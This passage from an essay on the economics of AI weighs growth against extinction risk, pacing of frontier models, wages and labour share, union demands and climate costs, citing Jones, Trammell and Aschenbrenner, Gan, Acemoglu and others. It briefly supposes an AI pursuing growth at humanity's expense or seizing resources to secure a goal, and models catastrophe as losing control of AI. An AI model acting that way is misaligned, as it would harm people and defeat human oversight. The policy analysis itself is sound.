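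where *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Americans' spending to avoid small risks of death implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, and average consumption is about $40,000, so *v* is about 6. Suppose the AI brings 10% growth. If the risk is 1% a year, the yearly cost is 6% of consumption, which is less than the gain. At 2% the cost is 12%, and society should switch the AI off at once.

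With the 1% risk, society should stop when *v* reaches 10. How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. A coefficient of 1 gives log utility, meaning that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. The value of life then rises so slowly that society should run the AI for 40 years, until people consume 55 times as much as today, despite a one-in-three chance of extinction over those years.

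With a coefficient of 2, well-being has a ceiling, however rich people become. The working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), uses a scale on which an American's well-being is 6 today and the ceiling is 7. In this case, society stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57%, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction.

Jones's second model has a one-time risk of extinction when AI is adopted, and it also allows for AI to improve medicine. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest chance of extinction that society should accept.

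| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When risk aversion is 2 or 3, medicine matters far more than wealth. Extra consumption soon brings people close to the ceiling on well-being, but an extra year of life is worth as much as any other year. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year on top of the death rate, so a constant level of well-being is worth 50 years of it when 1% of people die annually, and about 67 years when 0.5% do. A 25% risk of extinction reduces the expected value of those 67 years to 50. Longer lives alone justify a risk of about 25%, and growth adds only a few percentage points.

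When Jones gives the future more weight, the result depends even more on medicine. The acceptable risk of extinction falls toward zero if AI brings only wealth, which agrees with Bostrom's 2003 argument, but it can rise above 90% if AI also halves the death rate, because every later generation would live longer. The higher figure holds only if society must adopt the AI now or do without its medicine forever. If a safer version could bring the same cures ten years later, future generations would keep nearly all the benefit.

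Jones acknowledges that he leaves out spending on safety and the option to wait until the risk is lower. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and many would disagree. He calls his yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up," so they only illustrate the trade-off. According to Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*, he joined Anthropic in 2026.

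The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner also find that risk aversion is decisive. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), they model a danger that builds up as consumption grows. If the coefficient of risk aversion is above 1, society should tolerate very little risk of extinction no matter how much AI speeds up growth. Economists mostly use coefficients above 1, so wealth alone is a weak reason to risk extinction. The case for speed is much stronger if AI will soon save many lives.

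### What a one-year delay must achieve

Jones's value of life also gives a rough break-even point for a one-year delay, although he does not calculate it himself. If AI would raise growth from 2% to 2.5%, a year's delay leaves consumption about 0.5% lower in every later year. Extinction would end people's lives, which they value at about six times their consumption. Dividing 0.5% by six gives about 0.08%, so the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than 0.08 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,200. If AI would raise growth to 10%, the delay would leave consumption about 7% lower and would have to cut the risk by about 1.2 percentage points.

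Both thresholds are approximations, and they leave out the deaths that faster medicine would prevent. If AI immediately halved the number of deaths worldwide, a year's delay would lead to about 30 million more deaths, or 0.4% of everyone alive. For someone who counts only existing people, this adds about 0.4 percentage points to each threshold. It adds much less for someone who also counts future generations, because extinction would also prevent all later lives, which far outnumber the deaths from a year's delay.

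People who expect very fast growth therefore need a larger safety benefit before they support a delay, but they usually also expect more powerful systems, which may be more dangerous. Someone who expects only half a percentage point of extra growth, as Cowen does, would lose little by waiting a year. They could oppose the delay on these grounds only if they thought it would lower the risk by less than about one part in a thousand, or if they expected large medical benefits from AI.

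### The danger of standing still

These thresholds assume that the world is otherwise safe while it waits. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economist Philip Trammell and Aschenbrenner reject this assumption because dangerous technologies such as nuclear weapons already exist. If the world stopped developing and kept a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe, it would have a 37% chance of surviving for 1,000 years and less than a 1% chance of surviving for 5,000. Long-term survival is possible only if the yearly risk keeps falling toward zero.

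If the yearly risk of extinction depends only on how advanced technology is, the total risk is the yearly risk at each level of technology multiplied by the years spent there, added up over all levels. In that case, faster progress lowers the total risk by shortening the time spent at each level, even if it brings dangerous inventions sooner. Growth also makes people more willing to pay for safety, because they have more to lose and each dollar matters less to them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect risk to rise and then fall as countries get richer, as some kinds of pollution have done.

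Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high." Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer. Cowen recommended their paper in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), linking to the version cited here.

The effect can be small, however. In one of their examples, where the yearly risk is 0.1%, jumping ten years ahead in all technology raises the chance of long-term survival from about 65% to 65.7%. By the same arithmetic, delaying all technology by one year would lower that chance by about 0.07 percentage points. If the delay made AI even slightly safer, the gain could outweigh this loss. Growth can also be positive without being faster than it is today.

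The result can fail for AI for several reasons. One is that it assumes all technologies, including protective ones, speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if safety measures don't speed up with other technologies, perhaps because institutions learn slowly, faster technological progress can reduce the chance of long-term survival to zero.

The danger may also come from introducing a technology. Conference slides also titled *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) give the example of building an AI with unknown but immediate effects. If such an experiment is equally dangerous whenever it takes place, speed makes no difference to the total risk. If rushing makes it more dangerous, faster growth can raise the risk. According to a passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026), from the newsletter 2PM, this can cap the safest growth rate, but that rate stays above zero as long as existing technology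 poses any danger.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case that growth can make the world safer is stronger if governments respond sensibly to danger. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's early draft, a reader quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's objection that the draft treats safety policy as a single choice by the whole world. Real governments compete, and each suffers only part of the harm from a global disaster. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could overturn their result. They also say that their result is no argument against regulating risky technologies, and that it does not support Andreessen if he means that safety should never require giving up much consumption. Their case is a good argument against stopping progress in general, but a much weaker one against temporarily limiting the most dangerous AI.

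### Pacing the most capable AI

Pacing means limiting how fast the most capable AI advances so that safety work can keep up. Amodei, its most prominent advocate, also expects some of the fastest growth from AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argued that AI moves much faster than political institutions, citing how models went within four years from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

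Amodei argued in his September 2026 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier," that slower gains in capability could provide an extra year or two for alignment, testing and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He opposes a general pause, but in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2," published that November, he proposed legislation for the leading laboratories. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. Laboratories might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

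One objection is that rivals would catch up. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has published its own pacing proposals, estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. On those estimates, a rival would catch up during a two-year delay unless it slowed down too. Another objection, which Andreessen raised, is that such rules protect large companies. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture." But a waiting period for the strongest models would mainly restrict the leading companies, and how dangerous the models are does not depend on Anthropic's interest in the rules.

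In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models whether a government could limit both the danger and the delay. The model covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top experts at almost everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, defined as people irreversibly losing control of AI. The government wants to keep the risk below about 5% a month across three companies without delaying any stage of development by more than 12 months.

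Under one policy, the laboratories spend the first 12 months using all their computing power for safety research. They then follow the original development schedule a year late. Gan assumes that computing power quadruples during that year, so the same development work needs an eighth of the total instead of half, and the laboratories put the rest into safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. They lose all of it over the first two years, because they receive no services until development ends after 30 months.

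This works only if safety research is productive enough. Gan starts by assuming that a month of it at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later danger. The policy keeps both promises if the true productivity is at least 69% of that figure, and no policy can keep both if it is below 57%. If the figure is exactly right, a version with seven and a half months of preparation also leaves an 8% risk, and customers lose less, 4.1% of five-year value. But if safety research achieved nothing, slowing development could increase the risk, since people would spend longer with dangerous models. In that case, one rule Gan tests, shifting computing power away from development, would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

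These inputs are judgments. The 75% risk comes from the AI Futures Project, and Gan sets the productivity of safety research to match the group's view that strict safety rules could cut that risk to about 40%. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers give much lower median estimates, of 5% to 10%. The model also assumes that laboratories obey the rules and that assessors can measure the danger, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

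Gan also reports a finding by Koh and Sanguanmoo in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) that may help with this uncertainty. An adaptive speed limit, which can change as people learn about a technology's dangers, gives the best worst-case guarantee.

Pacing could be justified even if the risk at full speed were much lower than 75%. If it were 10% and Gan's policy reduced it in the same proportion, it would fall to about 1%, a reduction of about nine points. A reduction of only 1.2 points would justify a year's delay at 10% growth, or 1.6 points after counting the lives that faster medicine could save. If safety research is much less productive than Gan assumes, the delay might not be worthwhile.

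## Objections about workers, fairness and the environment

Jones and Gan weigh AI's benefits and dangers for society as a whole, but don't consider who receives the gains. Some critics say growth shouldn't be the overriding aim because fairness or the environment matters at least as much. Others don't object to growth, but think current AI policy will enrich a few companies and their investors instead of the public.

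The objection about who benefits matters even for Cowen's argument, which starts from the premise that life in a much richer society is better for virtually everyone. This has been true mainly because most people live from wages, and wages rose along with output. If AI raised output but not wages, a country could become several times richer without most of its people living much better.

### Whether growth should outrank fairness

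In *The Case for the Longer Term*, Cowen argues that growth does more to reduce poverty than traditional egalitarianism does. The sociologist Joshua Kim replied in the same symposium that compound growth can also be a reason to share more now. He wrote that even at less than 2% growth, American income per person would rise from about $60,000 to nearly $90,000 by 2050. He asked why people should make their grandchildren richer still when they could spread today's wealth more evenly. Kim would give up some growth for community colleges and a $15 minimum wage.

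Cowen's refusal to discount future well-being does not settle this, because a dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one. Suppose the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income. At 2% growth, average income will triple in 55 years. If someone on an average income gives up a dollar today, it must grow to three dollars to do as much good for someone on the average income then, which takes a return of 2% a year. If the person giving it up has a fifth of the average income, it must grow to 15 dollars, which takes about 5%. The argument for growth is therefore a better reason for well-off people to save and invest than for governments to cut help to the poor.

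### Acemoglu on automation and new tasks

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, has long studied how technology divides income between workers and the owners of machines. In his models, often developed with Pascual Restrepo, production consists of many tasks, and either people or machines perform each one.

Suppose an economy has 100 tasks of equal value, and people do 60 of them and earn 60% of all income, a proportion known as the labor share. If machines take over ten of those 60 tasks, the labor share falls to 50%. But automation also makes production cheaper, which raises output and the demand for people in the remaining tasks. If output rises by 30%, total pay goes up from 60 to 65 despite the lower share. If output rises by only 10%, total pay falls to 55. Automation can therefore raise or lower wages, but Acemoglu argues that the extra demand never brings the labor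 share back to where it was. The share can return to 60% if ten new kinds of human work replace ten tasks that machines were doing.

Acemoglu and Johnson (2023), in *Rebalancing AI*, reject the belief that new technology inevitably leads to higher wages and shared prosperity, which they call the "productivity bandwagon." Their book *Power and Progress*, from the same year, cites the early decades of Britain's Industrial Revolution, when textile machinery made factory owners rich while real wages barely rose and working hours grew longer. Wages rose later, after railways and other industries created new work, and after trade unions and voting reform gave workers more power.

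Cowen could accept much of this history, since British workers were far better off in 1900 than in 1800. Acemoglu and Johnson are more concerned with the people who lived through the decades in between, and they deny that the later improvement was inevitable.

### Cowen's debate with Acemoglu

Cowen and Acemoglu argued about this in *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (Conversations with Tyler, July 2026). Cowen said that automation had created the link between mass production and shared prosperity, and cited a French study that found no harm to the labor share up to 2019. He said that American wages were very high and that the labor share had fallen only from 62% to 60% after adjusting for pay in company shares, which he called "hardly a tragedy."

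Acemoglu replied that he was not against automation, but that prosperity could not rest on automation alone. He said data for firms and industries clearly show automation reducing the labor share, whereas figures for a whole economy combine its effect with those of many other changes. His work with Restrepo found that industrial robots lowered wages for people in jobs such as welding and painting. He credited new tasks with much of the wage growth after the Second World War, and said 40–50% of the work Americans do today relates to such tasks. When Cowen objected that machines often create the new tasks, Acemoglu agreed, and said AI could do so too. But he thought companies had a choice, because Japanese and South Korean carmakers had redesigned jobs around their robots in ways American companies had not.

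Cowen is right that the fall in the labor share he cites is modest. It reduces total pay by about 3%, which growth of 2% a year makes up in less than two years. But if AI cut the labor share from 60% to 45%, output would have to be a third higher than it would have been without AI to keep total pay the same. That would take less than four years if AI raised annual growth from 2% to 10%, but nearly 60 years if AI raised it only to 2.5%, as Cowen expects. Such a large fall with so little extra growth would be extreme, but it shows that the division of the gains matters more when the gains are small.

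Acemoglu expects the productivity gains from AI to be small. Acemoglu (2024) argued that neither economic theory nor data supported the industry's forecasts, and in a paper that year he estimated the total productivity gain over ten years at no more than 0.66%. In the 2026 conversation, he said he would revise that "up a little bit, but not radically," because models had improved faster than he expected while useful applications had developed slowly. Cowen suggested half a percentage point of extra productivity growth a year, which adds up to about 5% over ten years if it lasts.

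Acemoglu and Cowen disagreed less about regulation. Acemoglu wants "pro-worker AI," which gives people such as nurses and electricians the information and expertise to do more than they could before. Cowen asked whether a regulator would have to inspect how each organization uses AI and decide whether it helps workers. Acemoglu said he had never argued for that. He mainly hopes to change what technology companies aim for, with public policy in a supporting role.

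But a company that saves money by replacing its staff has little reason to change its aims. Acemoglu and Johnson, with the economist David Autor, address this more directly by proposing to tax wages and equipment more evenly, because American tax law makes it artificially cheap to replace a worker with a machine. Someone who puts growth first could support this too, since firms would then automate only where machines were more productive.

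### Recent evidence on pay and jobs

Employees' pay and benefits make up roughly half of US gross domestic income, a smaller share than around 2000. This figure excludes self-employed people's earnings, so it is not comparable with Cowen's 60%. The decline began long before companies adopted generative AI, and the figures do not measure how much AI has contributed to it.

The evidence on jobs is clearest for young people. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found signs that AI was affecting the youngest workers in exposed occupations most. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs had fallen relative to that of other workers. The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations, but that total employment has not noticeably fallen.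 Statistics Canada found that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so AI is probably not the only cause.

In early 2026 there was little sign of the growth that would compensate for such losses. Fortune's *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’* (2026) reported in March that the bank had found no such relationship for the economy as a whole. The Congressional Budget Office had nevertheless begun assuming in February that AI would raise output per worker, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. The think tank estimates that if recent productivity gains prove temporary, the error could add about $2.2 trillion to federal borrowing over ten years.

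### What unions and the AI Now Institute want

The AFL-CIO, the main US federation of unions, has nearly 15 million members. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists eight principles for AI at work. The unions want to negotiate with employers before they introduce new systems. They also want retraining, income support, advance notice of job cuts, and human review of automated decisions about hiring, pay and dismissal. The federation's president, Liz Shuler, rejected the "false choice" between American competitiveness and workers' rights.

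The unions went further in the AFL-CIO's *Resolution 7* (June 2026), which demanded economic policies that let workers share in the gains from technology and called for working people to decide "how and whether" companies develop and deploy AI. Giving workers notice and retraining would slow growth only a little and might make them less hostile to change. Letting them decide whether companies use AI at all could slow growth much more, because workers in a threatened occupation would have good reason to refuse it even where it would make everyone else better off.

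Unions also have interests of their own. According to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026), the building trades champion data centers as a source of jobs, while other union members fear that AI will take theirs. Semafor's *AFL-CIO skeptical of government AI stake* reported that Shuler was skeptical of a proposal for leading AI companies to give the government shares, with the returns distributed to the public. Public shares would spread the profits even to people who have lost their jobs, but they would not give workers a say over how employers use AI.

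The AI Now Institute, a policy research group that studies the power of technology companies, doubts that the promised growth is real. Its 2025 report, *Artificial Power*, counts "hypothetical economic growth" among AI's overstated benefits. The report also criticizes a "productivity myth," arguing that the benefits go to companies rather than to workers or the public.

Its co-director, Sarah Myers West, made this case to the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026. In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, West (2026) said that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend about $700 billion that year, increasingly with borrowed money. She argued that this spending takes capital away from manufacturing and small businesses. She warned that if the boom ended in a crash, it could cost American households more than $20 trillion, partly through their pension funds. She also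 objected to public support for the industry, such as a $1 billion federal loan to reopen a nuclear plant that will power Microsoft's data centers.

*Artificial Power* goes too far in denying that the public benefits, since more than a billion people now use AI and many pay nothing. It also said that no profitable uses were "even on the horizon." A year later, West acknowledged that AI companies' revenues were growing quickly, though she said they still subsidized their prices. But her point about public support does not depend on AI failing. If taxpayers bear part of the losses while shareholders keep the profits, companies will take risks that are bad for the economy, so anyone who wants lasting growth has reason to object.

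### The Republican split and public opinion

These concerns also divide the American right. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the president's annual economic report, presents faster innovation, infrastructure and deregulation as the foundation of "American AI dominance." Trump adviser David Sacks and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas want to stop states from passing conflicting AI laws, which they say would slow American companies in the race with China. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, think this approach favors technology companies at the expense of workers and families.

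Cruz championed a ten-year ban on state AI rules in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. Hawley and Mark Warner, a Democrat, later proposed that companies report layoffs caused by AI to the Labor Department. Bannon signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. The administration has continued to side with Sacks and Cruz. In March 2026 Trump again asked Congress to override state AI laws, and union leaders objected, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026).

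In AFL-CIO's *New Polling*, a 2026 survey with David Binder Research, more than 90% of working people surveyed favored rules to protect jobs and privacy, and 94% said workers should know if AI is monitoring them. The AFL-CIO, a union federation, had an interest in the result, and the published findings don't cover whether respondents would choose protection over growth.

In a 2025 Gallup survey of more than 3,000 American adults, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules. This is better evidence that Americans would accept some delay, although the question combined AI safety with data security and did not mention lower incomes. People who want rules may also doubt that anyone will enforce them well. Americans have less trust in their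 government to regulate AI than people in any other country surveyed, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s annual AI report finds a widening gap* (2026).

### The post-growth argument

Post-growth economists reject growth as a goal for rich countries because, they argue, economic activity is tightly linked to energy and material use, and extra income adds little to well-being once people have met their needs. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) extends this view to AI and argues that an economy that pursues endless growth makes AI more dangerous in several ways.

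Competition for profit leads companies to put speed before safety. If AI makes production more efficient, people will consume more instead of using fewer resources, which economists call the rebound effect. O'Neill and colleagues also fear that a superintelligent AI trained on the idea of endless growth could pursue it at humanity's expense and treat people as resources.

They would replace maximizing with "satisficing," which means meeting several minimum standards at once without pushing any single goal to an extreme. They follow the Doughnut, economist Kate Raworth's framework in which everyone has enough and resource use stays within the planet's limits. Their policies include caps on data centers' energy use, taxes on environmental damage, non-profit ownership of AI laboratories, and a preference for AI tools over agents that act on their own.

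The argument about competition is the most convincing, and many people who want more growth agree with it. But governments also race for military power, and could keep doing so even if the economy stopped growing. The fear that AI will adopt growth as its own goal is less well supported, because companies train models to follow instructions and complete tasks, not to maximize GDP. An AI with a modest goal could also be dangerous if it seized resources to make sure it achieved that goal.

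The premises about growth are also open to dispute. The psychologists Matthew Killingsworth, Daniel Kahneman and Barbara Mellers found in 2023 that happiness kept rising with income for most Americans in their sample, even at high incomes. Britain has roughly halved its domestic greenhouse gas emissions since 1990 while its economy has grown, although this does not show that rich countries can also cut their use of materials, land and water as they grow.

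O'Neill and colleagues also consider job satisfaction, which growth figures don't measure. They compared 417 occupations and found that in 2013 the jobs easiest to automate tended to be the least satisfying. In 2023 estimates, which account for generative AI, that pattern weakened or even reversed, and AI now threatens many jobs that people find meaningful, such as teaching and therapy. They would use the gains from AI to pay for a job guarantee in fields such as education and environmental restoration.

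### How much of AI's gains climate change could offset

*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) estimates the climate damage from AI-driven growth. It extends DICE, a well-known model in which the economy produces emissions, emissions warm the planet, and warming reduces output. The extended model, DICE-AI, adds a separate AI sector that speeds up innovation and automation but uses especially carbon-intensive equipment.

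They also assume that AI applications cut global emissions by 3 billion tons in 2035, and that AI could eventually prevent up to 42% of climate damage, for instance through better flood warnings, with half of that protection in place by 2050. In the model's scenario without AI, growth in income per person slows to 1.8% a year by 2100. The model compares this scenario with two others, one in which AI affects growth about as much as earlier computing did, and another in which it resembles an industrial revolution.

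| | AI like earlier computing | AI like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in income per person in 2100, before climate damage | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Extra warming by 2100 without new climate policy | 0.1°C | 0.8°C |
| Share of AI's economic gains offset without new policy | About a fifth | About a quarter |
| Share offset with the best carbon price | 3.6% | 1.1% |
| Share offset with a 2°C limit on warming | 10.6% | 3.0% |

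In the scenarios without new policy, the world's average carbon price, a charge per ton of carbon dioxide, starts at $6 in 2020 and rises 2.5% a year, to about $43 in 2100. In the more modest scenario, data centers and other AI equipment add 9.9 billion tons to yearly emissions by 2100, while the larger economy adds 12.8 billion. Making data centers cleaner would therefore prevent less than half of the increase.

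The best carbon price in that future is $105 a ton by 2050 and $291 by 2100. It gives everyone a reason to cut emissions wherever that is cheapest, so the economy can keep most of its growth with much less warming. It also makes AI a better investment by limiting climate damage that would reduce later returns. If AI resembles an industrial revolution, the best rate of investment in it by 2100 is 12.7% of output under the 2°C limit, compared with 5.1% without new policy.

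These results count against both stopping growth and ignoring the climate. Even without new policy, about three-quarters or more of AI's gains remain, and with a good carbon price, nearly all of them do. But the model uses a global carbon price, which no government can impose alone. The Climate and Community Institute's *AI First* accuses the US federal government of moving in the opposite direction by dismantling environmental protections to help the AI boom.

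The estimates also depend heavily on how much damage warming causes. The model assumes that, without AI's help, 3°C of warming would reduce output by 3.1%, and many economists think the true figure is higher. The model also treats humanity as a single household. But many poor countries would suffer badly from the warming, while much of the gain would go to AI companies and their shareholders elsewhere.

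### What Wealth Plus leaves out

Cowen's measure of wealth, Wealth Plus, includes environmental goods, so in principle it already accounts for much of this objection. A policy that lost a quarter of AI's gains to avoidable warming would not maximize Wealth Plus, so anyone who accepts his argument should support a carbon price as well as AI investment.

Wealth Plus is less helpful on fairness, because it measures a total. An extra billion dollars counts the same whether it goes to Nvidia's shareholders or to nurses, unless who receives it affects later growth. The measure includes leisure, but people who lose their jobs may not want the free time, and may also lose status and a sense of purpose. Constant surveillance at work might violate the absolute rights that Cowen places above growth, but he leaves the scope of those rights open.

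It also leaves out most of the interests of animals. In *The Case for the Longer Term*, Cowen admits that his book gives little guidance on weighing human claims against those of nature, and adds that no other philosopher has solved the problem. He says growth may be bad for the animal kingdom as a whole, because people take over habitats and torture animals on factory farms.
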